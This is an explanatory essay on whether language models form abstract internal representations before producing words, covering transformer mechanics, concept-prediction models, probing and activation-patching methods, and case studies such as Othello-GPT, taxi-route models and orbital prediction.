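# Do language models form abstract representations before they put knowledge into words?

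## The question, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where champagne is made is", a current model continues with "Paris". The prompt mentions neither France nor Paris, so the network has to supply the connection between champagne and Paris.

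There are two common accounts of how it does so. The first is that the model relies on patterns in text. Many passages in its training material contained "champagne", "capital" and "Paris" near one another, and training adjusted the network until "Paris" became a likely continuation of strings like this one. Nothing inside the network needs to represent a country or a city. The second account is that the network first forms a representation of France, uses it to form a representation of Paris, and only then converts that into a word. The network would then use the same representation of France if the prompt were in Japanese or described the country by its flag.

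Both accounts predict the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish between them. They may also both be true, since training on "patterns in text" could teach a network to compute "France, then Paris" when it runs. The dispute is about whether intermediate states exist, whether they are more abstract than words, and whether they cause the word that the model produces. Looking for them requires some knowledge of where in the network they could be.

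### From the prompt to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Engineers usually build this list without regard to meaning. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. Because no vocabulary of this kind connects "safety", "protection" and "security", as Zheng and Shani (2026) point out in *Conceptizer*, the network has to learn any relation between such words itself.

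Suppose the tokenizer keeps each word of the champagne prompt whole, which gives ten tokens at ten positions. For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. In OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model, this vector has 4,096 entries (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, 2026). The token "is" has the same embedding at positions eight and ten, but it should lead to "made" at position eight and "Paris" at position ten, so the difference has to come from the layers above.

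OLMo-3-7B has 32 of these layers, one on top of the other. At each position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding and which every layer reads and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in a form equivalent to this:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention part adds, and mₗ is what its feed-forward part adds. (Many papers call the feed-forward part the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.)

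Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in OLMo-3-7B. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. It has no access to later positions, so the vector for "country", at position five, cannot contain anything about champagne, which comes two tokens later. If the network forms a representation of France while processing this prompt, it can do so only at "champagne" or at one of the three positions that follow.

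The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (11,008 in OLMo-3-7B), applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. Both parts depend on parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed while the model runs. The fact that champagne comes from France is not in the prompt, so the network can only get it from the parameters.

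The residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. If one layer computes that the country is France and a later layer uses this, the information must be in the residual stream between them, at some position. This makes the search for intermediate states practical, since with ten positions and 32 layers there are 320 vectors to examine. The numbers a network computes for a given input are called its activations. Researchers who have a model's parameters can record every activation and change any of them while the model runs.

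The network's architecture permits both accounts. On the France-then-Paris account, lower layers might add information about France at position seven, where "champagne" appears. Attention would then carry this to position ten, along with information from position two that the answer should be a capital. With both in the same vector, a later layer would add information about Paris. On the text-pattern account, attention brings "champagne" and "capital" to position ten, and the upper layers raise the score of "Paris" directly from that combination, without any vector that represents France.

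After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Only the vector at the final position matters for the next token. In symbols:

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the final vector, LN is a normalisation that rescales it, W is the unembedding matrix, and p is the list of probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. One run through all the layers, from embeddings to scores, is a forward pass. Its product is a probability for "Paris", another for "the", another for "located", and so on through the vocabulary. A simple procedure outside the network then picks a token, typically, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes it, by sampling from the probabilities or by taking the highest.

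The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again with eleven positions instead of ten. The program repeats these steps for each new token, so a long answer takes many runs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. (A transformer is a network of the design just described.) Training adjusts the parameters to make the texts in the training collection as probable as possible.

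This objective scores only tokens. Zheng and Shani give the example of a text that runs "... practice the following sun". A model they tested gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each as the next word. The text continued with "safety", so standard training would lower the probability of "protection" just as it would for a word that made no sense. They propose an extra training signal that rewards a meaning across its possible wordings, using 9,061 groups of words that can replace one another in context. Ordinary training lacks this signal, but it could still give the network a reason to form something more abstract than words. It scores the output without specifying how the network should arrive at it, and an internal state for France would help to predict the next word in many different sentences, whereas a memorised string helps only in sentences that resemble it.

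### Three senses of "before"

The claim that a model forms an idea before putting it into words can refer to layers, to positions, or to reasoning that the model writes out.

Across layers, "before" means at an earlier layer in the same forward pass. The network computes its 32 layers in order, then scores the possible next tokens. If the vector at position ten represents France after layer 15 and Paris after layer 22 (the numbers are made up), both representations come before the word, even though the whole pass produces only one token.

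While a model writes "The answer, as most people know, is", its activations might already represent Paris several tokens before it writes that word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the network computes something at an early position in the text because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

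The paper compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which errors on later tokens do not affect what the network learns to compute at earlier positions. Myopic training does not reward preparing for later tokens, so any advantage of the ordinarily trained model measures pre-caching. Transformers learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that requires it. On natural text, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, showed little pre-caching, but the amount was no longer negligible in larger models.

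*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) complicates this. It describes a linear map trained to read upcoming tokens, up to five positions ahead, from the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2. The map relied less on features (units of meaning in the activations) that showed signs of pre-caching than on features that directly helped predict the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for what a linear map can read at short range.

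How far ahead the activations carry information about the text also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation over a prompt reveals about the tokens the model then generates. For strings from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token, the computation contained some information about the first few tokens but little about later ones. For path-finding problems, where a wrong first step can spoil the route, it contained relatively more information about later tokens. But a vector can contain information that the network doesn't use. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the text.

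Given a hard question, many current models first write out their reasoning, such as "Champagne comes from France, and the capital of France is Paris", and then answer. Here France appears as a word in the text before the answer. Writing it down affects the computation. The vector after layer 20 at one position can feed layer 21 at the next position, but it can reach layer 5 of a later position only through the token that the model writes. A written "France" re-enters at the first layer, so all 32 layers can process it. Since each token gets a fixed amount of computation, writing out steps also gives the model more computation.

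Coconut, a method surveyed in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026), is an intermediate case. It feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token, so its reasoning takes up positions in the sequence, like written reasoning, but contains no words. Ordinary written reasoning is already language, so it cannot show whether something more abstract comes before language. That question is about what happens in the layers of a forward pass and at earlier positions in the text.

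### Text generators with a message by design

For decades before neural networks took over natural language generation, engineers built programs designed to represent an idea before choosing the words for it. Reiter and Dale's 1997 article *Building applied natural language generation systems* lists the basic tasks as content determination, discourse planning, sentence aggregation, lexicalisation (the choice of words), the generation of referring expressions such as "she" or "the driver", and linguistic realisation.

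Most systems grouped these tasks into a few modules. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the usual three. A text planner selects what to say and outputs a structured set of messages, a sentence planner determines how to say it, and a realiser produces grammatical sentences. Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994) compared several generators and found that they had much the same modules in much the same order, although their builders had started from very different theories. Each module passed information to the next, with no feedback.

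Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, gives the example of a program that reports on a person's driving. Its input is a table of a car's speed at every second on two streets, both with a limit of 30 miles per hour. The program first finds three stretches of speeding: two on King Street, with top speeds of 35 and 33, and one on St Machar Drive, with a top speed of 32. It treats a single reading of 30 in the middle of the first stretch as noise in the GPS signal. It then merges the two King Street stretches into one record, which gives the street, the times, the top speed and the number of incidents. It ranks this record as more important than the one for St Machar Drive, which it drops. The program chooses words only after these steps. It selects "you" as the subject, the past tense of "speed" as the verb, "twice" as a modifier and "on King Street" as the location, to build the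 sentence "You sped twice on King Street."

The record in the middle of this process is an abstract message in a quite literal sense. It has English labels, but those are there for the programmer, and a different sentence planner could turn the same record into German or into a longer English sentence. Anyone can print it and read what the program is about to say. Anyone can also change the number of incidents from two to three, and the sentence will change with it. A system of this kind built for the champagne question would look up the country in a table of products and the capital in a table of countries, and would hold the pair France and Paris before it had a word of the answer. (Psychologists describe human speakers in related terms, with a "preverbal message" that precedes the choice of words.)

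The layers of an ordinary language model all have the same general form, and its designers don't assign some to content and others to wording. If the model has a stage at which the content of its output is settled but the wording is not, training must have produced that stage.

Reiter argues that a neural network which goes from data to text in a single step still has to make all the decisions that the pipeline makes, even if they are "buried" in the network. In one sense this must be right, because a report that mentions King Street and leaves out St Machar Drive reflects a selection, wherever it took place. But the network need not make that selection before it chooses the words, or represent it separately from them. It could choose content and wording together, token by token. Even the classical systems did not fully separate the two. According to the 2017 survey, the choice between a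 pronoun and a full noun phrase may have to wait until the system has made some decisions about the sentence.

### Models trained to predict concepts

Some researchers have tried to add the missing stage by building language models that predict a concept first and words second. This work began at Meta with *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024), which treats each sentence as a concept. An existing encoder, SONAR, turns each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into text in any of 200 languages. The largest version had 7 billion parameters and learned from English text only. In summarising news, it still scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, on average across the six languages that both officially supported (20.2 against 19.7 on a measure of overlap with human summaries),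 though its English was less fluent. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, February 2026) presented ConceptLM, which still outputs one token at a time but also predicts concepts. Each concept is a code, learned during training, that summarises four tokens, and the predicted code helps determine the tokens that follow. ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary GPT-2 model in the comparison using either 76% of the training tokens or 63% of the parameters. NCP-ArchPreview, from September 2026, applied the same idea to a model with 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens, placing an eight-layer concept module between two sixteen-layer halves of an OLMo-style network. It reached the final training loss (prediction error) of OLMo-3-7B after 51.3% of the tokens. Its average score across a wide range of benchmarks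 was 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B's after the first stage of training and 0.59 points higher after the second.

These systems use the word "concept" for different things. SONAR's sentence vectors are independent of language mainly because SONAR was trained to translate, so the Large Concept Model's success in other languages is due in large part to the encoder. A code for four consecutive tokens may start or end in the middle of a phrase, so even if it is called a concept, it may not be abstract or correspond to an idea such as France.

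The results also do not show that ordinary models lack such a stage. Barrault and colleagues allow that ordinary models may learn a hierarchy of representations implicitly, and the NCP-ArchPreview report describes the abstractions in ordinary models as a by-product of predicting tokens. The report's 8.9-billion-parameter concept model is larger than OLMo-3-7B, so the team trained an ordinary network with 40 layers to match its size. Over the first 200 billion tokens, the concept model's training loss came close to this network's but did not fall below it, and the concept model used 85% as much computation. At equal size, the built-in stage saved computation but did not predict text better than additional ordinary layers did. Those layers may learn to do similar work without being designed for it, or the four-token codes may not be concepts in any useful sense. The loss curves alone are not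 enough to tell which explanation is right.

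## What counts as an internal representation

To find out whether the layers of an ordinary model learn to represent concepts, researchers have to examine its activations, using a definition of "represent" that they can test. In machine learning, a representation is often just an internal vector, and in that sense every network has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions from their work and turns each into a test. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the state can be wrong about the property.

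In the champagne prompt, a researcher might suspect that the vector at position seven represents France after layer 12 (a made-up layer number). If the vector has the same value for champagne, sake and tequila, it carries no information about the country, so it does not represent France. Deleting it might still turn the output into nonsense, because later layers might depend on it for another reason, perhaps that it keeps other numbers in a workable range.

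If the vector does differ between French and Japanese drinks, but no later layer responds to the difference, the network contains the information without using it. A researcher could read off the country, but the network would answer "Paris" with or without it. This happens in real networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained the position of the discs in an easily readable form, but editing that information did not change its choice of move in the expected way, whereas it did in a four-layer network.

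The third condition is that the state can be wrong. Asked for the capital of the country prosecco comes from, a network might form the state it normally forms for French drinks and answer "Paris". If replacing that state with the one for Italian drinks changed the answer to "Rome", the original state caused the mistake. The embedding of the token "champagne" is present exactly when the token is, so it cannot be wrong in this way and only records the input.

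A state can carry information without being capable of error. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Harding instead defines information statistically, over all the activations that a task produces. The vector for prosecco can therefore fall on the wrong side even though it belongs to a set of vectors that usually separate the countries correctly.

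Some philosophers would drop this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it should not be a criterion for diagnosing representations. The paper also objects that Harding makes explanations less general by tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its own purposes. The condition is worth keeping when asking whether models have ideas before words, because it distinguishes a state that represents France from one that only records the word "champagne".

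### Reading a property with a probe

The usual test for information is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The simplest kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for an input z, turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the property is present. Researchers train w and b on labelled examples without changing the language model. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

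In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind for four concepts, including ambition and envy. For ambition, they built 11,854 short texts in matched pairs. In one pair, the first text has a speaker who aims for a million followers, and the second has a speaker who only needs the followers to see something. They tested probes on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 entries. A probe on the last token's embedding, which reflects only that token, did little better than guessing. Probes on the later layers did far better, so the layers must have combined information from the rest of the text.

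Harding gives this kind of evidence a precise meaning. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h). A sufficiently low error therefore guarantees a certain amount of information.

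Training a probe to predict a property from a network's activations doesn't guarantee that the network has worked out that property, even if the probe succeeds. Activations preserve most of the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute the property itself. A probe trained on enough drinks could learn which country each comes from, then predict "France" from any vector that still identifies the word "champagne". To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on this control task, and a large difference suggests that the activations contribute something beyond what the probe can memorise. In part-of-speech tagging,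 linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

The choice of control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control always gives a word such as "love" the same label, whereas in real text it may be a noun or a verb. This makes the control unnaturally easy for a probe that memorises. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To rule this out, each probe was compared with a control trained on the real labels shuffled among states at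 the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers reported in the main text did better than their controls.

Abdelwahab and colleagues instead limited the probe's capacity by compressing the activations until a probe needed fewer than 80 parameters, and it still detected the concepts with good accuracy. That makes it less likely that the probe learned the concepts itself rather than finding them in the activations. But no control of this sort tests the second condition, that the model uses the representation.

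### Changing activations to test use

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation by copying activations from one run into another. A researcher might run the model on the champagne prompt and on the same prompt with "sake" instead. They would then copy the vector at position seven after layer 12 from the sake run into the champagne run, and run the remaining layers. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", something in that vector helps determine the answer. If the output becomes gibberish, the result shows only that the edit disrupted the network.

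Even the change to "Tokyo" needs careful interpretation, because the copied vector may contain not only the country but also the word "sake" and the facts that sake is a drink and comes from rice. Patching position seven after the first layer might also produce "Tokyo", because a patch that early amounts to changing the word in the prompt. Harding points out that a patch isolates a property only if the two inputs differ in that property alone and the network represented it correctly in the run that supplied the vector.

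The direction of copying also matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), denoising means copying activations from a working run into a run with a corrupted prompt to find which ones are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising means copying activations from the corrupted run into the working one to find which are necessary. If two parts of the network hold the same information, replacing either one may change nothing, although restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that how the prompt was corrupted and how the output was scored could each change the conclusion. Some corruptions also seemed to put the network into states outside its normal range, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it usually works.

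Steering and ablation are more specific than copying a whole vector, because they change it along a single direction v, which may come from a probe. With v scaled to length one, they are

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

where α sets the strength of the push. If adding a "Japan" direction at position seven produces "Tokyo", and removing the "France" direction makes "Paris" less likely, the network probably uses those directions to represent countries. With a large α, however, almost any direction will disturb the output, so researchers compare the result with random directions of the same size. A cruder form of ablation sets a whole component's output to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, describes the result as outside the network's normal range by construction.

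An ablation may also remove more than its target. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which BERT, an older language model, prefers "waves" to "wave". If a researcher removes information about which nouns are singular and the preference disappears, the edit might also have scrambled information about which noun is the subject, which alone could explain the result. Harding proposes training probes for other properties too, and using only edits that leave those probes' readings nearly unchanged. An ablation may also leave the output the same even when the network normally uses the targeted information. A backup mechanism may replace what was removed, or the network may read the information in a nonlinear form that survives the removal of one direction.

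### Othello-GPT

These tests are hard to apply to ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of what a passage is about. For a board game, that list is the state of every square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the enclosed discs change colour. The transcripts named only the square of each move, so the vocabulary had 60 tokens, because four of the 64 squares are full from the start. The network received no information about the board, the rules or the colours.

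After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising transcripts would not explain this. The team trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On test games that included C5 openings, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

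The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random parameters. A nonlinear probe (a small two-layer network) reached 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. The nonlinear probe could therefore recover the board accurately only from the trained network, though it might have computed part of the board state itself.

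To test whether the network uses its internal board, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No transcript in the training data could have led to such a board, so the network can't have memorised which moves go with it. The edits also meet the third condition, because they made the internal board misrepresent the actual game, and the network's highest-ranked moves were then those that suited the altered board.

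The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. A linear probe can't get from "mine" to "black" because that requires combining the state of the square with whose turn it is. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong property.

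The simpler code also allowed simpler interventions. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream was enough to flip a disc and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

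Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the board appears at an earlier layer than the legal moves. At each layer, they read the board with their probe and the moves by applying the unembedding. Early in a game, the complete board usually appeared first. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board once few empty squares remain. So a network can use an abstract state and still reach its output partly by another route. Similarly, finding a representation of France that affects a language model's answer would not show that "Paris" always depends on it.

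### The taxi-route dispute

Othello-GPT performs well enough that an accurate internal representation of the board is a natural explanation. A transformer trained on routes through Manhattan is a harder case, because its behaviour suggested that it had no coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the routes from records of taxi rides, on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and on random walks.

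All three did well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The paper argues that legal next moves are weak evidence. It uses the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

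The team therefore tested longer continuations. The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses routes that end at different intersections or have different destinations, and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are valid after one route but not the other. The random-walk model did well on the distinction test but passed the compression test only half the time.

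The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the model's routes. The drawing contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better drawing, so the number of errors did not explain the result. When the researchers forced the model to take its least likely legal turn 75% of the time, only 51% of its routes remained valid. The two models trained on shortest paths produced no valid routes under those conditions. The paper concludes that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

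All of these tests except the probe use only the model's outputs. Bad routes could come from a bad map or from a good map and a faulty estimate of where the taxi is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. By comparing an activation with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time. This mostly confirmed the result of the earlier probe, which had already scored 99%, and the important new evidence came from interventions.

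In one test the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another one, from which a different turn would lead to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases the model chose the turn that was right for the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. To test whether the model also represents streets, they added an intersection's direction, fed the model a turn, and ranked the intersections by how much their directions grew. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. The model also has a "goal compass", a set of activations that encodes which way the destination lies. Removing it left almost all moves legal but cut success on the longest trips from 94% to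 23%. Removing a random part of the same size had no such effect.

The failures came mainly from errors in the model's estimate of its position. The directions for different intersections overlap (called superposition), so a signal for a wrong intersection can exceed a weak signal for the true one. The model then picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happened mostly on trips far longer than those in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of the states in Beckmann and colleagues' test routes but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Such states made up only 0.1% of the states in training-like rides.

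Many failures on the compression test arose during the long continuations, after the point where the test is meant to compare the model's two states, so the score measures more than whether those states match. In all 146 pairs of routes examined, the team correctly identified the shared intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

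The table compares the models by training data. The rows on legal turns, the linear probe, compression and distinction are from Vafa and colleagues, and the rest are from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
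| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the encoded location usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly from activations | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The interventions show that the random-walk model's incoherent routes don't imply an incoherent internal map. But the model is still an unreliable navigator, and Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map by what a model can generate, so it falls short of their standard. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, success on their run of the forced-detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Strengthening the position signal in this way helped, but many failures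 remained.

The original conclusion largely holds for the models trained on shortest paths. Probes can find the current intersection in their activations, but editing the encoded location rarely has the expected effect. The models seem either not to use this information or to use it in a form that the edit doesn't change. Steering their goal compass does change the direction of travel, so they have one useful spatial representation without a good map. Whether a transformer "has a map" depends on its training data and on which part of a map researchers test for.

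### Good predictions without the expected model

In the taxi case the internal map was better than the behaviour suggested. The opposite can also happen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

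F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned to represent these quantities, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the force.

The team fine-tuned the network on true forces and then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

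The researchers' inductive bias probe fine-tunes a model on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, rather than training a classifier on the model's activations. It then checks whether the model's new predictions agree for inputs in the same state and differ for inputs in different states. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for agreement on identical boards, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained one. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello models to predict the board, the predicted boards often had errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. These findings are compatible with the steering results, because steering shows that the model already uses its representation of the board to choose moves, while fine-tuning tests whether the model also uses it for a new task.

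The orbital result also depends on how the model received its input. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network's embeddings and found that they represented space poorly. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated vectors. Even after training, points on a circular orbit were split into four blurred clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

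Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict planetary orbits from continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. When a network could attend to a long stretch of the orbit, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. It developed internal representations of gravitational force when its attention was restricted to the most recent positions. Researchers looking only for gravity in the long-context network would have missed the ellipse it used to predict the orbit.

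## What makes a representation abstract

A network can represent something without representing it abstractly. A language model might form one state for France when it reads "champagne" and an unrelated state when it reads a description of the French flag. Each state could carry information about France, affect the answer and sometimes be wrong, but the model would have no single representation of France to use in both cases.

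Researchers studying brains and neural networks usually call a representation abstract if it stays the same when the surface of the input changes (invariance), or if it still works in combinations new to the system (recombination). This differs from the everyday sense, in which abstract things are intangible ones such as justice. A state that responds only to the English word "justice" lacks invariance, despite its intangible subject. A state can represent France, a physical place, and still be invariant if it is the same for champagne, the French flag and the Eiffel Tower. Whether a model has ideas before words depends on invariance and recombination, so concrete subjects are as suitable for testing this as intangible ones.

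Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define invariance as

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here x is an input that expresses the concept, f(x) is the network's representation of it, and T is a set of changes that preserve the meaning, such as translation or a new question format. A model's whole residual stream can't satisfy this equation, because if the right answer is "(b)" to a multiple-choice question and "Paris" to an open one, the network has to keep track of the format until it answers. The equation can hold only for part of the activations, perhaps a single direction, while other directions vary with the format. Such a direction would also make recombination possible, because a later layer that learned to read the country from it in open questions could also read it in multiple-choice questions.

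### Two geometric tests

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from brains. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) addresses it with two measurements. The parallelism score measures whether a variable shifts the activity in the same direction in different conditions. Cross-condition generalisation measures whether a linear decoder (another name for a linear probe) trained on some conditions still works on others.

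Suppose a network encodes the country (France or Japan) and the question format (open or multiple-choice). Averaging the activations for each combination of country and format gives four points. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how an arrangement that passes the tests differs from one that fails them.

| Condition | Aligned | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| France, open | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
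| Japan, open | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| France, multiple-choice | (0, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Japan, multiple-choice | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |

Subtracting the France point from the Japan point gives one difference for open questions, d₁, and another for multiple-choice questions, d₂. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

In the aligned arrangement both differences are (4, 0), so the cosine is 1. In the scattered one they are (4, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. (Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing the points and keep the highest score. The other pairing of the scattered points also gives 0.)

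A test of cross-condition generalisation could train a decoder only on open questions. The decoder would put its boundary halfway between the two open points, at x = 2, and label anything to the right "Japan". In the aligned arrangement, it classifies both multiple-choice points correctly. In the scattered arrangement, both multiple-choice points are at x = 3, so it labels them both "Japan" and gets one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. The scattered arrangement also gives 50% when the decoder is trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open ones, or when it is trained to decode the format for one country and tested on the other.

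Yet a decoder trained on all four scattered points can read both variables perfectly. The line 3x + y = 11 separates the countries, since 3x + y is 0 and 10 for the French points and 12 for both Japanese points. The line y = 0.5 separates the formats. Testing an ordinary probe on new examples of the conditions it was trained on would therefore not distinguish the two arrangements.

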